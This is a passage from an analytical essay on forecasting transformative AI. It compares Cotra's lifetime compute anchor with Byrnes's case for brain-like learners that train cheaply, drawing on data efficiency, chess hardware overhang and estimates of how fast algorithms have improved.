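Cotra's main economic objection to the lifetime anchor is that companies could already have paid for that much computation, yet none had trained a transformative model. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and she thought several companies would have spent far more if they expected a large profit. Even after she multiplied lifetime compute by a thousand, the hypothesis implied a substantial probability that a transformative model would take less computation than AlphaStar, and a large probability that one could be trained for $30 million to $1 billion.

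She quantified this argument by adjusting her probability distribution. She ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, left the weight of those above 10^27 unchanged, and reduced the discount steadily between the two on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10^24 keeps about a quarter of its original weight. The change removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's total probability, compared with less than 5% for most of her other hypotheses.

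Cotra also drew on how markets and technologies usually behave. If a transformative model were that cheap, investors would have been badly undervaluing AI companies, and world economic growth might have jumped from about 3% a year to about 30% without passing through intermediate rates. She thought AI would already have been far more valuable in 2020 if the hypothesis were correct, though she did not claim that markets are always efficient or that progress is always smooth.

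Byrnes's reply that nobody can run an unknown algorithm is consistent with Cotra's estimate, which covered only the algorithms of 2020 and a few years of work. But on Cotra's reasoning, every later, larger run that fails to produce a transformative system is further evidence that the computation required is high. Byrnes would expect those runs to provide very little evidence about how much computation a brain-like learner needs, because they all use deep neural networks. He would also expect the eventual success to need much less computation than many of the failures.

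Spending since 2020 supports one of Cotra's premises. Companies that now spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres would clearly have paid a few million for a transformative system, so unwillingness to spend cannot explain why they have not trained one. Byrnes's answer is still consistent with this, but evidence for it has to come from something other than failed training runs, such as neuroscience or a small system that learns unusually efficiently.

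The market argument also applies to the search for the algorithm. If a $2 million run would produce a transformative system, the missing algorithm is very valuable, and companies can hire people to look for it. Their failure to find it so far is some evidence that it is hard to find, but not that it would need more computation once found.

### What happened to Cotra's forecast

Cotra combined her six hypotheses with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to reach a central forecast of transformative AI in the 2050s. Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), relying on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, which compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data. Crox assessed Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander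 thinks most of the criticisms also apply to Cotra's original.

Cotra came close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper. She didn't account for training runs getting longer, which made total computation grow faster than she expected. Her large mistake was expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year. According to Epoch AI's data, their efficiency improved by about 200% a year, which means it tripled annually. She had based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition and had warned that she had researched algorithmic progress less than any other input.

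Alexander reports that effective compute, meaning computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms using it, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the forecasts. Over five years, the actual rate gives a factor of about 140,000 and the forecast rate about 600. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI.

The choice of biological anchor affected the forecast much less. Alexander finds that the forecast hardly changes if one keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized model trained on tasks that take hours to days, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. So the success of Cotra's spending and price projections is not evidence for the lifetime anchor.

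The corrected rate of algorithmic progress does allow a rough test of her version of that anchor. Five years of threefold gains would divide her two medians, 10^27 FLOP before the discount for affordable runs and 10^28 after it, by 3^5, or 243:

10^27 ÷ 243 ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

10^28 ÷ 243 ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP

Grok 4 used about 12 times the larger figure, and the economy has not changed on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This counts against the lifetime anchor as Cotra framed it, but not decisively. Her distribution had a long tail of higher requirements, a transformative system might take years to affect the economy, and gains measured on language models may not carry over to what a transformative system has to learn. The test provides almost no evidence about Byrnes's version, because Grok 4 did not use a brain-like algorithm.

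Alexander also considers Yudkowsky's criticism that some new paradigm would make Cotra's calculations irrelevant. He sees no such shift as of 2026. Progress has mostly followed measurable trends, with one break around 2024, when developers began giving models more computation to work out their answers. This record favours people who expect steady improvement from known methods, but it could look the same until shortly before someone finds a new paradigm.

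Other forecasts have moved in the same direction as the corrected model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that compute-based models now centre on the 2030s, while the latest large survey of experts has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. They caution that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against. If the earlier dates are right, developers may build AGI with known kinds of algorithms, using hundreds or thousands of times the computation of a human lifetime, before anyone discovers how to do it with as little computation as a brain uses.

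## Could a machine learn as cheaply as a brain?

Cotra and Byrnes both start from 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime's computation, but their estimates of the compute needed for training differ by nearly five orders of magnitude. They disagree about the inefficiency factor, the ratio of the compute a machine needs to the compute a brain uses. Cotra's median is about 1,000, so training would take twice the compute of Grok 4. Byrnes's best guess is far below one, so a university laboratory could do the training with a handful of good chips.

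### Why Cotra multiplied by a thousand

The neural networks of 2020 needed far more experience than a person gets. Cotra calculated that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. By her count, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on about 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar on about 10,000. None of them came close to transforming the economy, and she did not expect more capable systems to need much less data.

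She also expected a larger network to take more computation to train, both because it does more arithmetic on each example and because it needs more examples to set its additional parameters. If a machine needs ten times the brain's FLOP/s to run, it may therefore need about 100 times the computation to train.

Cotra then considered Paul Christiano's informal comparison of human artefacts with their natural counterparts. The artefacts tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy in operation and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. She thought training a mind was more like making an artefact than operating one. She also allowed for what a baby may know at birth, such as what faces look like or how objects separate from their surroundings. Programmers might have to find out by trial and error how to build that knowledge in, or use extra computation while the machine learned it.

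She settled on 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", in her own words, and gave it a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, with a longer tail upward. The median is therefore a weak guide to her view, which allowed for values far above and far below it. She put more weight on extrapolating from neural networks directly, using a formula of this form:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

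The middle term is the time it takes to get feedback on the network's performance. It is about a second when a network predicts the next word, but it could be years for skills whose results take that long to appear. A network that ran at 10^16 FLOP/s and needed 10^15 examples would take 10^31 FLOP to train if each example lasted a second. Cotra's medians for this family of hypotheses ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, or inefficiency factors of ten million to 100 trillion.

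She thought the lifetime anchor could be right only if a network much smaller than a brain was enough and could learn from feedback every few seconds, or if researchers found within two to five years how to train a large network on far fewer examples than the trend implied. She considered both unlikely.

### Why Byrnes expects a factor below one

Byrnes replies in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that the need for so much data is a property of deep neural networks. A machine that used the brain's algorithm would presumably need about as much experience as a brain. Training it would then mean running it for some decades, so any inefficiency in running it would make training inefficient by the same factor. On this view, Christiano's two ranges are competing estimates of the same number.

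Byrnes rejects both ranges because he thinks they count the inefficiency of machines twice. Carlsmith's estimate already converts spikes and synapses into the arithmetic that a computer would need. Byrnes illustrates the mistake with electricity. If a computer needs 200 kilowatts to do what a brain does on 20 watts, it is 10,000 times less efficient. Nobody should then multiply by another 1,000 because artefacts are generally worse than organisms, and conclude that the computer needs 200 megawatts. (The 200 kilowatts was his rough figure from 2021. The two or three H100s that would match the central estimate of a brain's speed draw about 2 kilowatts.)

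The double-counting objection is convincing against the analogy with artefacts, but not against Cotra's argument from data. If engineers find a worse program than the one Carlsmith assumes, they will need extra computation that his estimate does not include. Byrnes avoids this problem by assuming that they find the brain's own algorithm.

Byrnes uses another comparison to argue for a factor below one. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in nanoseconds, but it takes vastly longer if it simulates a pocket calculator's chip transistor by transistor. Simulating neurons that run a learning algorithm is like simulating the calculator, and it has a factor of one by definition. Programming the algorithm directly should take less computation. Byrnes imagines a loop of 30 neurons that only produces a steady rhythm. A programmer who understood the loop could replace it with a single line of code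 that computes a sine wave. Chips also switch about ten million times faster than neurons, so they can use step-by-step methods that would be too slow in a brain.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes takes off a factor of about 100 for this saving, and says that he offers no justification for the number. It may be too large. Carlsmith's central estimate already replaces a faithful simulation of a synapse's chemistry with between one and 100 operations, so Byrnes may be counting part of the saving twice. The sine wave is also a favourable example, because the circuit does one fixed thing that a short formula describes. Much of what a cortex does depends on what it has learned about the world, and there may be no shorter way to write that down. Byrnes expects to save only about a factor of two by leaving out functions that an AGI would not need, such as smell.

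Cotra and Byrnes are also estimating different things. Cotra's figure is for the methods of 2020, whereas Byrnes's is for an algorithm that people understand and have spent several years making efficient. He explicitly excludes the first thrown-together versions. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that the new kind of AI will reach a stage where it matches top human experts but needs about 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, and will then improve gradually. If that is right, Cotra's median could describe the first such system and Byrnes's estimate a much later one.

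### Can one gaming GPU do it?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes makes several claims about training that seem inconsistent at first. He guesses that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, and he expects training to take "maybe a couple weeks" and use 1,000 times less compute than language models did in 2022. Elsewhere he gives 10^14 FLOP/s as an upper bound for running such a system, and about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s as the speed of an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU released in 2022.

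20 years at the upper bound: 10^14 × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP

two weeks on one RTX 4090: 8.3 × 10^13 × 1.2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 10^20 FLOP

The card falls short by a factor of about 600. Two of Byrnes's footnotes explain most of the difference. The first bases the comparison with 2022 on GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the requirement at 2 × 10^22. An RTX 4090 would take more than seven years to do that much arithmetic even at full speed. In the other footnote, Byrnes concedes that training on a single consumer GPU might take "many months". The two-week figure is for something like ten H100s, which he expects researchers to use instead. At 40% of their peak speed, these would perform about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in two weeks.

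The remaining factor of 13 has to come from lower compute requirements. The running speed could be well under the upper bound, and Byrnes thinks a machine would need far less than 30 years of experience, since the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults. A learner that ran at 10^13 FLOP/s for 15 years would use about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is what the ten H100s provide. His numbers can therefore be reconciled only by assuming a running speed one-tenth of the upper bound he defends.

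| Claim | Training FLOP | Inefficiency factor, with a lifetime at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 for two weeks | 10^20 | 0.0001 |
| Ten H100s for two weeks | 5 × 10^21 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 times less than GPT-4 | 2 × 10^22 | 0.02 |
| 10^14 FLOP/s for 20 years | 6 × 10^22 | 0.06 |
| Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor | 10^27 | 1,000 |
| Cotra's medians for brain-sized neural networks | 10^31 to 10^38 | 10^7 to 10^14 |

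The choice among Byrnes's figures hardly affects the overhang. Even 6 × 10^22 FLOP would take 130 H100s two weeks, at a cost of about $130,000 at $3 per chip-hour. All four figures assume the right algorithm, and that assumption matters more. Byrnes's list of ways he could be wrong about the hardware by a factor of 1,000 or more begins with the possibility that researchers will miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

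### What evolution supplied

For some 600 million years, natural selection shaped the nervous systems that led to the human brain. If part of the brain's learning happened through evolution, a machine would have to acquire that part another way.

People rely heavily on what they already know when they learn something new. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018). They built a simple platform game and removed cues that players normally use by drawing ladders, keys and monsters as plain blocks, hiding which surfaces would bear weight, or turning the game on its side. Several of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers masked the main visual cues together, the time to finish rose from under two minutes to over 20, and many players resorted to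 memorising moves. An artificial learner on a smaller version of the game did about as well without most of the cues as with them, because it had never used them.

The experiment undermines any comparison between an adult and a network that starts from random numbers. It weakens the lifetime estimate much less, because that estimate already includes childhood. Most people learn from experience what a ladder or a key is for. The 10^24 estimate leaves out only the knowledge that evolution built in, and the experiment doesn't separate that knowledge from what people learn.

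The size of the genome limits how much knowledge evolution could have stored in it. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while leading AI models take up terabytes. Cotra puts the genome at only 750 megabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters carries two bits. Patel concludes that evolution cannot have stored anything like a trained network. He thinks it instead found good settings and objectives for the learning process. Byrnes likewise describes the cortex as a roughly uniform learning algorithm made of 100 million similar units, and notes that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees.

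Their argument limits the length of the recipe, but even a short program can take an enormous search to find. Cotra tested the possibility that the search is fairly easy by considering the mouse, whose genome is about as large as ours. She estimated that if researchers could search over a genome's worth of parameters using one hour of play for each, they could have produced a mouse-sized learner for about $2.25 million in 2020. Despite various attempts, nobody had a system that could learn a complex new game in a few minutes, which she took as substantial evidence that the search is harder than that. Byrnes hopes to shorten the search by studying the brain. He thinks a small team that understood the cortex could find the remaining settings by trial and error.

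### Sparse brains and dense chips

Even the right algorithm might run badly on the chips that make up the overhang. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than their rivals. Neural network researchers had to wait decades for GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Today's AI chips suit today's networks, so they might not suit a brain-like algorithm.

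A GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. Brains are sparse, meaning that most possible connections between nearby neurons do not exist and most neurons are inactive at any moment. A commenter under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimates how much computation this mismatch could add. If the cortex has at most a tenth of its possible local connections, a GPU that treats it as a full table must process 10^15 entries, most of them zeros. At 100 updates a second, that takes 10^17 FLOP/s instead of the 10^14 that Byrnes allows, and the lifetime total becomes 10^26 FLOP.

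The same commenter raises a problem with memory. A single learner that takes one step at a time uses each stored number once per step, so the chip has to fetch about a byte for every operation. At 10^14 operations a second, supplying the data would take a hundred RTX 4090s. Byrnes answers that a person's knowledge might fit into a few gigabytes. The commenter is not convinced and argues that efficient circuits are seldom compact. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it has to use all its parameters to work out a single point, while a larger table would need to look up only a few entries.

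Developers could ease the memory problem by training many copies at once, since copies with identical parameters can share each parameter the chip fetches from memory. That again depends on whether a brain-like learner can pool the experience of many copies. Manufacturers could also design chips for sparse computation, but those chips would not be part of the hardware that already exists. If these objections are right, they probably raise the factor by a few orders of magnitude, which would eliminate much of the overhang at the central estimate but leave the training run possible.

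The brain looks even better when compared on energy, but energy matters less to the question because electricity is cheap. *More than MACs* (2025) equates the energy a whole human body uses in 25 years, at 100 watts, with the energy needed to train a language model of 10 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Byrnes calculates that a machine drawing 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would cost about $2 an hour to power.

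### Less experience can take more computation

Cotra's argument from data assumes that a learner that needs more experience also needs more computation. That need not be true. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill, and compute efficiency is how few FLOP it needs. Dividing training compute by experience shows how far apart the two can be:

| Learner | Experience | Training FLOP | FLOP per second of experience |
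|---|---|---|---|
| Person to age 30 | 10^9 seconds | 10^24 | 10^15 |
| GPT-3 | 10^11 seconds of reading | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^12 |
| AlphaStar | 10^13 seconds of play | 10^23 | 10^10 |

By Cotra's count, AlphaStar went through 10,000 lifetimes of experience with a tenth of the computation of one human lifetime. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives 13,300 years of self-play, or about 440 lifetimes, which would raise the last figure in the table to around 2 × 10^11. Neither program could do most of what a person can, so the table does not give an inefficiency factor. But it does mean a large gap in data is poor evidence of an equally large gap in computation.

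According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models typically train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Patel estimates that a person encounters 200 million tokens by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, though the ratio would be 50,000 to 500,000 for models trained on 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens.

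Larger networks learn more from each token, so one might hope to close the gap with size alone. Patel argues that this cannot work, using a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022:

error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When developers divide their compute optimally between size and data, the second term is about 0.82 times the third. An infinitely large network would remove the second term, so the third could grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the error. Developers could then cut their data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve. The formula describes one family of networks trained on text, so it cannot be used to predict how another algorithm would perform.

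Children learn from their senses as well as from words. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that sight, sound, touch and the other senses might supply as many tokens as a leading model's training text, or more. Patel's estimate for sensory data is lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel and Byrnes both answer that people born blind or deaf receive much less sensory data and are just as intelligent, which is a strong argument against the view that the quantity of sensory data explains human learning.

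The brain's advantage in language is smaller in computation than in data, and may even reverse. The commenter who worries about sparse connections estimates that the language areas of the cortex perform about 10^22 FLOP over a lifetime, compared with 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3. On that estimate, the brain uses 30 times less computation than GPT-3, whereas it uses several hundred times less data. His figure assumes that these areas run at 10^13 FLOP/s, and it counts only the useful operations, not the zeros that a GPU would process.

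#### Two hours of Atari

Old video games allow a cleaner measurement, because the machine learns from its own play. DeepMind's DQN, a 2015 program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score, played 200 million frames of each game, or about 38 days. The professional tester who set the human scores had practised each game for about two hours. A later benchmark, Atari 100k, gives machines the same two hours on each of 26 games. The program makes 100,000 decisions per game and holds each one for four frames, or 400,000 frames at 60 a second. A score of 0% corresponds to random play and 100% to the human tester.

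EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), passed the human level with a median score of 109% and a mean of 194%, though it remained below the tester on many games. It learns to predict how the game will respond and uses those predictions to plan its moves. In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Max Schwarzer and colleagues reached a similar level without planning. Their program, BBF, used a much larger network and trained more heavily on its stored experience. EfficientZero V2 (2024) raised the median to almost 130%.

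These programs need about 500 times less play than DQN, but they do far more work on each moment of it. DQN reviewed 32 stored moments after every four decisions, which makes eight for each decision. BBF reviews 32 moments eight times after every decision, or 256:

DQN: 50 million decisions × 8 = 400 million moments reviewed

BBF: 100,000 decisions × 256 ≈ 26 million moments reviewed

The amount of play fell by a factor of 500, but the number of moments reviewed fell by a factor of only about 16. Each review also takes much more arithmetic in BBF's larger network, so total computation fell far less than play did, if it fell at all.

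BBF's total computation is still modest. One data-centre GPU can train it on a game in less than a day, which is under 3 × 10^19 FLOP even for an Nvidia A100 running at full speed. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 7 × 10^18 FLOP in two hours. On this narrow task, a machine that learns from experience therefore already uses at most about four times the brain's computation, and it starts without any of the tester's knowledge of ladders and monsters. However, it learns only one game. Nobody has shown that a machine can come as close to the brain's computation when it has to learn language, science and the skills of a job.

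Byrnes disputes that such results show human-like efficiency. In a comment under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, he discusses AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which played about 40 million games against itself. Even if somebody proved that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games and could imagine the rest, he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about the program. People largely stop attending to the world while they replay a memory, so the replay takes up part of their lifetime instead of adding to it. He is right to count imagined games when estimating the overhang, because the computer has to run them too.

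The essay concludes, less hopefully for low-compute training, that most of the methods that could plausibly close the data gap would use more computation than leading systems do now, both in training and in operation. It gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, perhaps with some ordinary additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but estimates that the system would need more than 1,000 times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. Byrnes replies that no existing general learner can spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He adds that his main reason for expecting low compute is his estimate of what the brain does, not sample efficiency.

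In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen proposes that developers could improve both kinds of efficiency at once. They would train networks far larger than the data seems to justify, using small, carefully filtered datasets and very large parameter updates. The proposal requires only familiar kinds of algorithms, but it remains a conjecture.

Language models learn from experience much less efficiently than people do. Patel notes that a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task, whereas a student would do a textbook problem once or twice. The model must also already have some chance of success, so companies pay human experts to produce examples in one field after another.

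### Where the 100,000-fold figure comes from

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that language models seem to learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans". It sounds like a measurement, but a footnote shows that it is a projection:

10^29 FLOP for a future GPT-6 ÷ 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime = 100,000

The estimate of 10^29 FLOP assumes that training runs keep growing at their historical rate, and the comparison holds only if the resulting model is as capable as a person. The paper appeared more than a year before OpenAI released its actual GPT-6, called Astra. Grok 4's training run used 1/200 as much compute as the estimate. If a run of that size had produced a human-level system, the same calculation would give an inefficiency factor of 500, and if such a system took 10^31 FLOP, the factor would be ten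 million. The paper's factor therefore depends on a guess about how much compute human-level AI will take, so it isn't independent evidence that machine learning is highly inefficient.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how far software could improve before it matched the brain's efficiency, and they think software could go well past that point. One reason they give is that a brain, unlike a computer, cannot use one stored connection in several places. They also suggest that brains are drastically undertrained. If the balance between size and data that suits neural networks also suits brains, the ideal amount of training data for a human brain would be about 10,000 times what a lifetime provides.

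People cannot live for thousands of lifetimes, so the human brain may have evolved to be large in order to learn as much as possible from each year. A machine without that limit could reach the same skill with less computation by using a smaller network and more experience. This argument supports a factor below one better than the pocket calculator does, because it doesn't depend on how much biology Carlsmith's estimate includes.

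The idea would also explain a puzzle that Byrnes describes. Raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky estimated the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes attributes the undertraining explanation to Carl Shulman and accepts that it may be partly true, but doubts that it is most of the answer. His doubt is partly because people stop improving at many skills long before they run out of time to practise, and partly because he sees no reason for the cortex to follow a formula fitted to language models.

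### Who is looking for the algorithm

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued for learning from experience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect imitation of human data to reach its limits and want AI agents to learn instead from long streams of their own actions and the results. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The result is strong evidence that machines can learn advanced skills from experience, but generating a thousand new proofs for every human one takes a lot of computation.

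Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which became publicly known in early 2026. The company's credibility at that point came from his earlier programs, which learned to play games at a superhuman level, but those games had exact rules and allowed unlimited practice. The company had not yet presented a learning system of its own.

In May 2025 Keen Technologies, which the game programmer John Carmack founded in 2022 and Sutton joined a year later, demonstrated a program that learns to play on a real Atari console, watching the screen through a camera and moving the joystick with motors. Unlike a simulated game, the console keeps running while the program computes its next move, so the program has to cope with delays that researchers normally ignore. The demonstration is a more realistic test of learning from experience, but it did not establish a large gain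 in efficiency.

Flapping Airplanes launched in January 2026 with $180 million from investors to train capable models on far less data. It did not present a model or benchmark result at launch. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by a group that included OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has been more secretive. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that AI models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that he had ideas about why but could not discuss them freely. By then the company had not released a model or a research paper.

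According to Patel, the largest AI companies plan instead to automate AI research with their existing, inefficient methods and then have the automated researchers work on sample efficiency. Patel leaves open whether systems that learn so poorly from new experience could solve that problem. Byrnes expects language models to help with the search only in the way that programming libraries and search engines have.

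## How much have better algorithms got out of the same hardware?

A brain-like learner would have to get far more out of existing chips than present methods do. Past software improvements give some idea of how large such gains can be and how people find them. The gains are easiest to measure in chess, because chess programs have competed for decades and the Elo system turns their results into ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the available points.

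### A modern program on a 1994 computer

IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It searched 200 million positions a second, according to Coding Horror's *Chess*. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a forum author who writes as hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. Hippke ran 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, played slowed versions of itself and a series of older programs. Hippke slowed Stockfish by limiting the number of positions it could search, then used old benchmarks to match each limit to the processors of a given year. The 1997 rating below comes from a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021).

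| Computer | Year | Stockfish 8's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Modern desktop | 2019 | about 3,400 |
| Pentium II, 300 MHz | 1997 | about 3,000 |
| 486, 100 MHz | 1994 | about 2,850, Kasparov's level |

With better software, an ordinary desktop computer could have matched Kasparov three years before the supercomputer Deep Blue did. Even a 1995 Pentium runs Stockfish at only about 6,200 positions a second, less than 1/30,000 of Deep Blue's speed.

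Hippke also compared the slowed Stockfish with the best programs that ran on the PCs of each period. At its widest, the gap was slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. Grok 4's training used 500 times the central lifetime estimate, which happens to fall in the same range. The chess figure is for running a finished program, whereas the lifetime argument is mainly about training one. Still, the chess hardware was clearly hundreds of times more powerful than the task required, even though the best programs available at the time needed all of it.

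The gap shrinks on still older machines. On a 386, a processor from the 1980s, Stockfish can examine so few positions that good software helps less. Hippke suspects that future programs will not increase the overhang beyond a factor of 1,000.

Programs built on neural networks did worse in the test. Leela Chess Zero reached about 3,000 points at the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish reached the same level with about half the compute. With modern GPUs, neural-network programs can beat conventional ones. Hippke thought that some old machines might be unable to run a large network, but a commenter under *Measuring hardware overhang* replied that chess networks take up less than a gigabyte and a computer could load them one layer at a time. An old machine could therefore run one, but slowly. Today's GPUs might be similarly ill-suited to a brain-like learner.

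Another objection was that the test gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which a 486 could in principle use but almost nobody had in 1994. Hippke estimated that memory and related advantages helped by about a factor of two, which shortens the ten years by perhaps 18 months.

The experiment shows that a 1994 computer could have run the program, but not that programmers in 1994 could have written it. Stockfish's developers test new versions by playing them against old ones, and the same testing would have taken far longer on 1994 computers.

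### An old program on a modern computer

Paul Christiano offered a prize for the reverse experiment in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), because he wanted to know how easily people can improve software. Hippke tried it in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). In one attempt, Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, so the results could not show how far behind it was.

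A comparison of Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, was more informative. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, a good processor for under $1,000 became about eight times faster:

software: 32^(1/8) ≈ 1.54 times better a year

hardware: 8^(1/8) ≈ 1.30 times faster a year

Giving Stockfish 3 the faster hardware closed 30% to 50% of the rating gap, so hippke credits algorithms with the remaining 50% to 70%. The test used only very fast games. At modern speeds, extra compute adds little to a program's rating, so it takes many times more compute to match a modest improvement in the software. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) finds a larger role for hardware, with computing power explaining 49% to 94% of the improvement in a group of fields that includes chess, Go and weather prediction.

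The improvement in chess was gradual. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the ratings of the best programs between 1984 and 2018, and found none that equalled ten years of ordinary progress. The largest, in 2008, equalled four years and coincided with both a much better program and a change to faster test computers. In 2013 Katja Grace studied progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and several kinds of mathematical problem. She found, as Hernandez and Brown report in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), that algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware, mostly in small increments. She warned that her figures were probably optimistic, because fields that progress quickly attract more attention and are easier to measure.

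Chess may be a poor guide to AI in general. A commenter under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* argues that problems with unusually long histories are ones where progress was unusually slow. Christiano had already acknowledged that chess was not the most relevant field, and chose it because it has clear measurements going back a long way.

### The compute needed for a fixed score

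Training accounts for much more of the cost of a language model than of a conventional chess program. Researchers therefore usually measure algorithmic progress by choosing a score and tracking how much training compute developers need to reach it. If one model reaches the score with 10^23 FLOP and a model trained a year later reaches it with 10^22, algorithms became ten times as efficient that year.

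*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance fell, using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. It measured performance by how well a model predicts the next word in standard collections of text. The compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. The widely used figure of threefold progress a year comes from this estimate.

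Other estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, gives a best guess of tenfold a year. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports 16-fold to 60-fold a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

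| Estimate | Score held fixed | Fall in compute per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Prediction of text | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 | General capability | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI, 2023–2025, median | Index of ten benchmarks | 16× | none given |
| MIRI, 2023–2025, weighted mean | Index of ten benchmarks | 57× | none given |
| MIRI, forecast for the next year | General capability | 20× | 2× to 200× |

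The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A score for predicting text doesn't reflect most of the improvements developers make after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to reason through mathematics problems. Benchmark scores do reflect those improvements, but they also rise when developers tune their models to the tests.

MIRI's figures also measure catching up to existing capabilities. For each level of the index, the researcher found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and drew a line through them. A company that is catching up knows that the result is possible, and it can use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute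 that trained the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute that followers need, but nobody could use it to build the first brain-like learner, because there would be no teacher.

Much of the remaining spread comes from having few data points. Some of MIRI's lines pass through only two or three models, and the yearly rates range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Ho gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. A line through those two points implies a yearly improvement of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold. A commenter suspected that MIRI's result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, which used a lot of compute for their ability. The researcher removed both and still got a mean of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold, and the commenter conceded the point.

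Ho's 2024 study has a different weakness. It assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. A critic has calculated that, after correcting for this, the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho's interval of 2-fold to 50-fold seems a fair summary of current knowledge. All these estimates are for steady progress along one line of technology, so they can't be used to predict how much computation a new kind of learner would save.

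### Gains that appear only at large scale

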